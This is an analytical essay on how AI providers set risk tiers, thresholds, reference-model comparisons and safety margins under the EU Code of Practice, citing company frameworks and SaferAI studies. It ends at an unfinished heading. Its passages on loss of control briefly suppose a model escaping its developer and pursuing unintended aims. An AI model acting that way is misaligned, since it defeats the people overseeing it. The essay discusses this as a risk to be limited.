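A model that reaches a tier is not automatically unacceptable. The provider must also describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A typical rule is that the provider may release a model at a given tier only with that tier's safeguards. Measure 4.1 separately requires the provider to justify how using the tiers "ensures" that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

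This duty is the hardest part of the measure. Suppose a company's rule is that it will offer a model able to break into corporate networks only to vetted users. The tier is measurable and the rule is clear, but neither shows why the remaining risk is acceptable. To justify that risk, the company needs some idea of how many criminals would get through the vetting, what they would do with the model, and how much damage is too much. So although a provider may define its tiers without reference to risk, it can hardly avoid considering risk in the justification. It should have the information to do so, because Measure 3.4 already requires it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk.

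### Capability as a stand-in for risk

A *capability threshold* is a tier defined only by capabilities. A *risk threshold* is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Capability thresholds are attractive in practice because a company can test a model on a set of tasks and get a result that Koessler and colleagues describe as much less uncertain than any estimate of risk.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that company frameworks measure capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one runs behind filters on the company's servers and anyone can download the other. The risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whom they would attack, and how well the victims defend themselves. Two capabilities that each look harmless can be dangerous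 together. Testers also infer capabilities from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), so a provider that relies on benchmark scores is two steps removed from measuring the harm.

It isn't clear whether this makes companies too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and have neglected how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. Murray and colleagues worry about the opposite error, because a company that hasn't measured the risk can't show that its safeguards reduce it enough. Both could be right, since a company might be too strict about biology and too lax about hacking, and it couldn't discover this from capability thresholds alone.

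Risk thresholds would solve this if anyone could estimate the risks well. Koessler and colleagues point out that the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who the attackers are and where society is vulnerable. They suggest dividing an estimate among several assessors, partly so that no one assessor can steer the result. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps attackers come up with the idea, another how much it helps them acquire the material, and so on up to release.

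Whether a model meets a risk threshold also depends on how the threshold is defined. If a company counts only harm within twelve months, it may miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build. If it limits only the expected damage (probability times severity), it treats a certain loss of €20 million the same as a 1 percent chance of losing €2 billion. For systemic risk, the second case is surely more worrying. Regulators of other industries more often set several limits, allowing a lower probability for larger accidents.

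### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company should first decide how much risk it would accept. It would then build *risk models*, which trace the paths from a capability to harm, starting with a few important scenarios because nobody can list them all for a general-purpose technology. The company would use these models to look for the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and for the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level would become the capability threshold, and from then on the company would mostly test capabilities. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide which requirements to impose on power stations.

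The proposal also allows a company to compare a model's estimated risk with the limit directly, as a backstop in case the capability thresholds are wrong or out of date. If the estimate is above the limit, the company could be required to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more thorough tests, but would not necessarily have to stop the release.

One exception in the proposal is too generous. A company whose estimates suggest that a capability threshold permits too much risk may keep the threshold if it has good reason to think the estimates are unreliable. But the proposal is based on the premise that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so a company could invoke the exception almost every time. If the same exception applied under the Code, a provider that used it would have no justification for its tiers, because it would have dismissed the only evidence that they keep risk acceptable.

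Later work differs on whether risk limits should be binding. In the survey by Schuett, one of the proposal's three authors, the response on binding limits was neutral, which fits the cautious role that he and his co-authors gave to risk thresholds. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, want the limit to be binding.

### From a risk tolerance to a tier

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) sets out the stricter approach, which starts with a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, the developer states this level as probability times severity per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead describe a harmful scenario and limit its probability. The paper's example is a 10 percent yearly chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.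 That figure is presumably meant only to show the format, since few people would consider such a risk tolerable.

The developer then translates the tolerance into two measurable quantities. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, usually the model's score on some test. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often testers get round them. If the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one.

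For example, in the scenario where criminals use a model to attack hospitals, experts estimate four quantities twice, once assuming no AI help and once assuming the criminals have the model without safeguards. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Illustrative estimate | Without AI | With the model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups attacking hospitals | 20 | 30 |
| Attacks per group per year | 5 | 10 |
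| Chance that an attack succeeds | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per successful attack | €2 million | €3 million |
| Expected damage per year | €20 million | €135 million |

The last row is the product of the four above it. The unprotected model would add €115 million of expected damage a year. Campos and colleagues compare a risk tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. Suppose the company has allotted €20 million of expected damage a year to this scenario.

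The experts also estimate how the added damage depends on the model's score on a test of hacking tasks. They think a model scoring 40 percent would add €20 million a year, and the company's model, which scores 60 percent, would add the full €115 million. The tier therefore begins at 40 percent, and below that score the company needs no safeguards for this scenario.

At a score of 60 percent, the safeguards have to remove at least €95 million of the €115 million in added damage. If the damage falls in proportion to the share of misuse they stop, they have to stop about 83 percent of misuse, which is the control threshold for that score.

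Any two of tolerance, capability and controls now determine the third. If the company halved its tolerance to €10 million, its safeguards would have to stop 91 percent of misuse. If it kept the tolerance at €20 million but the best available safeguards stopped only 70 percent, it could accept a model that would add at most €67 million without safeguards, which corresponds to a score somewhere below 60 percent. Campos and colleagues think this last case is the usual one, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and the main thing a developer can vary is the model's capability. They want a developer that can't reach the required level of control to stop development until it can.

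The sum treats safeguards as a single number, but there are several ways for them to fail. Filters on a company's servers achieve nothing once someone has stolen the model. Campos and colleagues therefore want separate indicators for security against theft, for safeguards against misuse, and for what they call *assurance processes*, which provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm will not do so. No process of the third type offered high guarantees for large language models in early 2025. Their own fictional example concerns theft. A model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, would need the third level on a scale of protection against theft, in order to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent. (By a slip, the sentence in the paper has damages "below" $500 million.)

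The method is logically sound, and it would give a provider the argument required by the last part of Measure 4.1, from a stated level of risk to a particular tier and safeguard. Its weakness is the inputs. If each of the four estimates in the right-hand column could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, but the expected damage could still plausibly lie between about €34 million and €540 million. At the low end, the model adds €14 million, which is within the tolerance, so it needs no safeguards. At the high end, the safeguards must stop 96 percent of misuse. The same evidence would support both conclusions, and a factor of two is optimistic for most of these quantities.

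### What quantitative risk models have produced

SaferAI has tried the method with real estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper builds nine models of different cyberattacks, using the same four quantities as the example above. It divides each attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and expresses the result as economic damage per year.

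The researchers based their estimates for the case without AI on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of the nine scenarios. Each expert saw a model's results on benchmark tasks and estimated how a model of that ability would change each quantity, giving a range to express uncertainty. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers prompted language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and combined them into a total, which produced a distribution of possible damage.

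In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It rose significantly again for a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. The risk increased because AI made attacks both more numerous and more effective. AI did not consistently benefit either beginners or skilled attackers more.

The spread of the estimates matters more for setting tiers. The experts disagreed much more about quantities without an upper bound, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 percent. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. A provider most needs estimates for the tier its model has not yet reached, where the experts agree least.

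The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of the effect on the unbounded quantities and of total risk were lower, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder. Their estimates also had less uncertainty than the human ones, especially for highly capable AI. A provider that used simulated experts to set its upper tiers would get lower and more confident risk estimates than human experts would give, with no evidence that those estimates are more accurate.

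Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They published them so that other experts could see where they disagree, and their methodology paper makes a good case for doing this. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, the model clearly needs revising. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. But Koessler and colleagues had advised companies not to let risk estimates determine decisions, and the first detailed attempts at such estimates, made within the following year, did not remove the reason for that advice.

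The prospects also differ between risks. Murray and colleagues designed the method for all four of the Code's specified risks but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where records of past damage are relatively good. In other fields, there is little data linking actual harm to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk so far. They do not claim that the method covers diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

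A provider that distrusts precise figures can use broad bands. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and others whose bands each cover one or more orders of magnitude. In the hospital example, the company would report damage in the tens or hundreds of millions of euros a year, because it knows little more than that. The Code accepts estimates in this form. A provider could still set its tiers cautiously by planning for the higher band.

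### Tiers in company frameworks

Most leading AI companies had published safety frameworks with tiers of some kind before the Code existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve of them for SaferAI. The table compares four of these, using the 2025 versions that the paper assessed.

| Company | Tiers | Harm the company wants to prevent | Notable gap |
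|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Detailed security measures for High but not for Critical |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with its own safeguards | Catastrophic harm | No defined standard of safeguards for ASL-4 |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly a single "Critical Capability Level" for each danger | "Severe harm", not defined | No acceptance criteria for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) |
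| Meta | Levels up to "Critical", tied to threat scenarios | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as fraud on a massive scale | Safeguards must reduce risk to "moderate" levels, not defined |

The row above describes an earlier version of Anthropic's framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that, according to Stelling and colleagues, explicitly moved away from promises to pause unilaterally.

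All four companies define their tiers by capability, as the Code requires, but some tiers are easier to measure than others. One of OpenAI's tiers, for AI that improves itself, is fairly exact. To reach it, the company would have to make an advance comparable to the one between two of its earlier models, o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. This can be measured only after several months of the development the tier is supposed to warn about. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (help to an attacker) without specifying how much is meaningful.

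Meta starts with a list of catastrophes, describes how each could come about, and then names the capabilities that would make it possible. One of these catastrophes is an automated attack that compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, and one of the capabilities Meta connects to it is solving complex hacking exercises as well as a professional. This is close to the order Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that Meta attaches no probabilities. Meta has not signed the Code, so the AI Office can't hold it to Measure 4.1.

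Google has signed the Code, which requires signatories to define tiers for four risks, including loss of control, and to justify their use. Its position on misalignment would be difficult to defend under that requirement, because in its public framework Google DeepMind calls its misalignment levels exploratory and attaches no explicit acceptance criteria to them. Google may have told the AI Office more than it has published. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, alongside the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

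Companies that quantify the harm they want to prevent give very different figures. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's figure for economic damage is at least a hundred times higher. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept, so neither has a risk threshold.

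### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. Total scores range from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Analysis and evaluation, the area most relevant to tiers, includes whether a company has stated its risk tolerance.

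| Company | Total | Analysis and evaluation | Stated risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 3% |
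| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% |

The last column shows that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall but only 23 percent on risk tolerance, so companies have little to learn from one another about setting it.

The frameworks also lack the other half of the derivation. None sets a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them, so none has an equivalent of the 83 percent in the hospital example. No company showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50 percent on that criterion, because it explains why certain capabilities require certain levels of security.

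The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Anthropic leads mostly because of its governance score of 49 percent. Without governance, OpenAI would lead with an average of about 33 percent against Anthropic's 29. Risk tolerance makes up 35 percent of one area and therefore less than 9 percent of the total, so a company could publish an exemplary risk tolerance and barely move up the ranking.

The totals are also limited as measures of safety. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise in one document, not what they do or how well they do it, so a company with careful practices and a short framework would score badly. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study, so companies are scored against SaferAI's own theory. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The criteria also differ from those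 of the Code, which does not require a numerical tolerance, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company meets 18 percent of its commitments under the Code.

A company can say how much risk it would accept without knowing how much risk its model poses, just as a regulator can limit deaths from a new kind of plant before anyone has built one. Companies might complain that SaferAI marks them down for lacking numbers while warning against the use of its own, but this is only partly fair. Their low scores for stated tolerance are harder to excuse than the lack of reliable risk estimates. The scores also suggest that signatories will probably find the duty to justify why their tiers keep risk acceptable the most difficult part of Measure 4.1.

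Tiers also have to stay in place when models exceed them. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but outsiders could not tell, because companies often revise their frameworks without explanation. The Code requires every update to come with a log of what the provider changed and why, so the AI Office can at least ask why a provider removed a measurable tier.

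## Judging a model by comparison with existing models

Tiers and risk thresholds both measure a model against a fixed limit. A provider that can't estimate its model's risk with much confidence may find it easier to show that the model is no more dangerous than models people already use. Under this relative standard, a model is acceptable if it adds little or no risk to what already exists. The provider then only needs to estimate the difference between two risks, and some errors cancel out. If a test understates the abilities of both models by about the same amount, the comparison may still be right.

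### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The *marginal risk* of a model is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, the provider's previous model, competitors' models, or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Whether a model's risk is judged acceptable can depend on which baseline is chosen.

Suppose experts think the criminals who attack hospitals would cause expected damage of €45 million a year if they had access to a new model with its safeguards in place. The company releases a model only if it adds at most €5 million a year to the expected damage. The figures are invented.

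| Baseline | Expected damage under the baseline | Added by the new model | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | €20 million | €25 million | No |
| The company's previous model | €35 million | €10 million | No |
| The best competitor's model | €42 million | €3 million | Yes |
| The best open-weight model | €50 million | Nothing | Yes |

The open-weight model is the most dangerous in the table because criminals can run it without filters. If they can already download it, withholding the new model would change little, so the last row is the best guide to the effect of this one release. But hospitals would still suffer €30 million more damage a year than they would without AI, which the last row does not show.

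Even the "nothing" in the last row is correct only if one model is a perfect substitute for another. Some criminals may lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model and would only use a convenient app. The baseline can also change if a competitor withdraws its model or improves its filters, although nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show that company frameworks use different baselines. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a baseline "without generative AI". Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This test becomes much more lenient once several models can enable the same scenario, because none of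 them is then unique. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

A baseline with a fixed date has the advantage that it doesn't rise as models improve. But it becomes harder to use every year, since testers have to work out what people could have done with tools hardly anyone still uses.

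### The European transport rule

Railway engineers have a relative standard called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB alongside other criteria for acceptable risk, including ALARP. Because the comparison is of overall safety, a new metro line may be less safe in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

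A related method is to compare a new system with one already known to have an acceptable level of risk, as davidjosearaujo explains in *Use of reference system*, a set of course notes. This is stricter than allowing comparison with any existing system. EU railway rules also require that the reference system would still qualify for approval today.

GAMAB works well for railways partly because a new train usually replaces an old one. If the new train is as safe and carries the same passengers, total risk stays the same. A new AI model often joins the models already in use, including those of competitors, so total risk can rise even if every model passes the comparison.

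### Safe reference models in the Code

Appendix 2 of the Code uses comparison mainly to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. It introduces two labels, *safe reference model* and *similarly safe or safer model*, which providers apply to one systemic risk at a time. A model could be similarly safe on biological weapons risk but not on cyber offence, so the Code doesn't allow the trade-offs between risks that GAMAB does.

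A model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and its Model Report has been delivered to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

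Samwald and colleagues presume that a provider knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters. This practically rules out competitors' closed models. An open-weight model could qualify, but a full assessment would need more than its parameters. So the reference model will usually be one of the provider's own earlier models.

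A new model is similarly safe or safer than the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. After identifying the model's risks, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for how the harm could come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
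3. The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The third condition covers dangers that benchmarks miss. A new model might score the same as the reference model but cost a tenth as much to run, so criminals could afford many more attacks. Samwald and colleagues list scalability and the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a provider could hardly ignore this difference.

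Appendix 2 also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. It does not specify how wide, and the requirement is in tension with the second condition, which allows the new model to score the same as the reference model or even slightly higher. Suppose both models score 50 percent and each score could be off by three points. The new model's true score might be 53 and the reference model's 47. A provider applying the margin would therefore want the new model to score clearly below the reference model. The margin requirement should probably prevail, because Appendix 2 expressly applies it to the benchmark comparison.

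A provider whose model qualifies is exempt from several duties:

- It needn't have independent outside evaluators test the model before release.
- It needn't give outside evaluators free access to the model after release.
- It needn't update the Model Report every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified.
- It needn't publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it needn't publish a summary of its Framework either.

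Under the Code, a provider whose model is similar to a safe model still has to decide whether its model's risks are acceptable and justify that decision in a Model Report. The report must also explain how the two models meet the conditions of Appendix 2. However, outsiders examine the model less because of a comparison the provider made itself.

The Code uses an open-weight baseline only for security. Under Commitment 6, a provider needn't protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense if a thief wants the most capable model available. It is less convincing if the provider's model is weaker in general but better at biology, and Commitment 6 doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths.

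### Models marketed before the Code

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. Without this exception, there would have been no reference models when the Code came out, because no model had completed the full assessment.

But a release date is poor evidence of safety. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a research assistant. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's finding that, before mitigations, models like it were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The released version had safeguards and may well have been safe enough, but under Appendix 2 OpenAI could use it as a reference for biological risk without showing that it was, as long as there were no reasonable grounds to believe otherwise.

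If an existing model has caused no known harm since its release, that record justifies some confidence about frequent, minor harms but very little about rare, catastrophic ones. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year would get through its first year without one 99 times out of 100.

The exception matters less each year for the most capable new models, because they outscore every model from early 2025 and so fail the second condition. It remains useful for smaller, cheaper models that match the best models of an earlier year. A provider that wants to compare such a model with an older one could reasonably assess the older one once by current standards. This would bring the Code closer to the railway rule that a reference system must still qualify for approval.

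### How risk can build up across releases

The classic objection to relative standards is that small increases compound. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk after eight releases can reach 1.1⁸, or about 2.14 times the original. A company that releases a model every two months could double its risk within 16 months, even though no model was more than 10 percent riskier than the one before it.

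To permit such a chain, Appendix 2 must first allow a similarly safe model to become a reference itself. Suppose model A completed the full assessment, including tests by outside evaluators. The provider skips the outside tests for model B because it is similar to A, and then wants to compare model C with B.

Appendix 2 doesn't expressly forbid this, but the better reading is probably that B doesn't qualify as a reference. B can be a reference if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A provider could argue that B did this by completing every part that applied to it, but Appendix 2 elsewhere refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for similarly safe models, which implies that B has not completed all of it. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a chain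 of models that no outsider has tested would work against that aim. If A predated the Code, the provider's reading would even allow a chain in which no model had faced an independent evaluation under the Code.

Even on the lenient reading, steps of 10 percent would be hard to defend. The new model must not score noticeably higher than its reference, and the provider may disregard only gains that don't materially increase the risk. The Code doesn't define "materially", but 10 percent more expected deaths would surely be a material increase. But nobody can measure systemic risk to within 10 percent, so a provider could miss an increase of that size in good faith. Smaller steps would be even harder to detect, although at 2 percent each, the risk would take about 35 releases to double.

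Appendix 2 does not cover larger increases in risk when a model goes through the full assessment. A provider can release a clearly riskier model, justify it as acceptable, and use it as the reference for the next one. Only an absolute limit can then stop risk from rising from model to model. In the Code, that limit is set by the provider's tiers and other acceptance criteria. It stops the rise if the criteria stay fixed, but not if the provider raises them whenever a model comes close.

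Risk can also build up across companies. Suppose five companies take turns releasing the leading model, and each compares its model with the best one already on the market. Each can truthfully claim to have added only 10 percent to the risk, yet after eight releases the risk has more than doubled and no company accounts for much of the increase. Appendix 2 gives little support for this argument, because companies know too little about one another's closed models, but a company could still make it elsewhere in its justification. As a simple precaution, each provider could report two comparisons for every release, one with the latest models and one with a fixed baseline that it is not allowed to update.

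### Safeguards tied to competitors' conduct

Some companies go further and let their own safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. This provision is in version 2, which was published in April 2025 and was still the version listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that December. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one, because if every company stayed only slightly more protective than the least careful developer, they would all weaken their safeguards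 as that developer did.

Anthropic's policy has moved further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that the policy always had an exception. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

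Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk. But it turned some of its stronger commitments, such as protecting its models against theft by the most capable states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

The July 2026 version, 3.4, keeps this structure. For models that could largely automate AI research, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a clear lead, or if all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment doesn't cover a close race against careless competitors, where it would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

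The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may not lower total risk. If a criminal can get the same help from four other models, withholding the fifth achieves little. The careful company also loses revenue, influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models, while the least careful companies set the pace of development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

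But every company can make this argument. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can show that its marginal risk is close to zero, and together they can justify any level of risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund share the worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

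The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal refused by one company can go to another, whereas a model that escapes from one developer does harm regardless of what the others do. If five companies each run an independent 1 percent risk of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one such event is about 4.9 percent. If one company stops and the others don't speed up in response, the chance falls to about 3.9 percent.

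Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it fairly positively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they pointed out that keeping the pledge alongside its exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy makes this harder to do quietly. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. These are good rules for presenting the argument honestly, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic can use it to justify.

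Events in late 2026 suggest that a leading company can hold back alone, at least to some extent. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The delay shows that a company can use part of its lead to wait, but not that it could wait a year while others continued.

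The Code, which both companies have signed, contains no exception for careless competitors. The risks that must be acceptable are those "stemming from the model", and a provider might argue that harm which would have happened anyway doesn't stem from its model. But if the AI Office accepted this argument from one provider, it would have to accept it from all, and each dangerous model on the market would make the next one easier to justify. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which safety arguments were adequate for all relevant developers. The AI Office can do roughly that for models on the EU market, which weakens the case for letting a provider there justify its model's risks by pointing to competitors.

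## What a safety margin is and how one is calculated

Measure 4.1 requires a provider to leave a *safety margin* between the risk it has assessed and its fixed limit, to allow for what the assessment may have missed and for what may change. The provider can state the margin as a difference ("two hours below the limit") or as a ratio ("a fifth of the limit"). Engineers call the ratio a *safety factor*.

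### Limits, margins and backups

For example, suppose a hoist's rope breaks at 5 tonnes and the manufacturer rates the hoist for 1 tonne. The breaking load is the limit. The margin is the 4 tonnes between the rated load and the limit, and the safety factor is the ratio of the limit to the rated load, which is five.

The manufacturer may have tested 20 pieces of rope and found, with 95 percent confidence, that the rope's average breaking load lies between 4.8 and 5.2 tonnes. This *confidence interval* covers only the chance variation in the tests. The margin also has to allow for rust, wear, careless operators, and any difference between the ropes in use and the ropes tested.

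A *conservative assumption* changes the estimate itself. The manufacturer might assume that every load swings, which increases the strain it calculates. An AI provider could assume that a model has reached a dangerous tier until there is evidence that it has not. If the provider then adds a margin for the same uncertainty, it counts that uncertainty twice.

A safety margin makes a hoist's rope less likely to snap, while a *backup safeguard*, such as a brake that catches the load, limits the damage if it does. A hoist with a very strong rope but no brake can still kill someone, as can one with a worn-out rope and a good brake that jams.

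### Safety factors in engineering

The EU's Machinery Directive sets a factor of five as the general rule for lifting ropes and doubles it for machinery that lifts people. American rules for airliners require a factor of 1.5, which means the structure must bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service and hold it for at least three seconds. Extra strength makes an aircraft heavier, and manufacturers compensate for the small factor with better knowledge of the loads, extensive tests and regular inspections. The right factor therefore depends on how bad a failure would be, how well the engineer understands the structure, and the drawbacks of extra strength, such as added weight.

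In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), the philosophers of risk Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson describe five problems that safety factors protect against. The load may be heavier than expected, or the material weaker. The theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect, or the structure may fail in a way nobody knew about. Someone may also make a mistake in the design or construction. Engineers can often attach probabilities to the first two problems, but rarely to the others.

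### Uncertainty factors in toxicology

Toxicologists face a problem closer to that of AI providers, because they have to judge the danger to people from tests on something else. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration recommended a hundredfold margin for chemicals in food. The agency's rules still limit a food additive to one hundredth of the largest amount that did no harm to test animals, unless the evidence justifies another factor.

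If the highest harmless dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms could then take in 35 milligrams a day.

The factor of 100 began as a judgement. Toxicologists later interpreted it as 10 × 10, with one ten because humans may be more sensitive than animals and the other because some humans are more sensitive than others. In the 1990s the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme split each ten again, dividing the first into 4 for differences in how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and 2.5 for differences in how the body reacts to it. A toxicologist with good data on one of these differences can now replace that part of the factor and keep the default for the rest.

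More factors apply when the evidence is poor, for instance if the animal study was short or found no harmless dose. Four factors of ten would multiply to 10,000, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2002 review recommended a maximum total of 3,000 and advised against setting an acceptable dose at all if the total would be higher. The same rule would make sense for AI, because a provider that needs a very large margin to cover gaps in its knowledge doesn't know enough to justify a release.

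### Fixed factors or probabilities

A fixed safety factor doesn't measure how likely a failure is. Two bridges with the same safety factor can have very different chances of collapse if one carries a predictable load and the other doesn't. In *probabilistic design*, engineers instead assign probabilities to the possible values of the load and the strength, and make the structure strong enough to keep the chance of failure below a target.

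Doorn and Hansson consider the two approaches complementary. Probabilities are better for comparing safety measures and setting priorities. But if an engineer overlooks a way for the structure to fail, a probabilistic analysis in effect gives it a probability of zero, whereas a generous safety factor still provides some protection. The European standard for structural design, EN 1990, combines the approaches. It gives engineers fixed factors for ordinary calculations, so they don't have to repeat the regulator's probabilistic work. It supports these factors with a reliability target, which for most buildings corresponds to roughly a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure over 50 years.

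### What AI lacks

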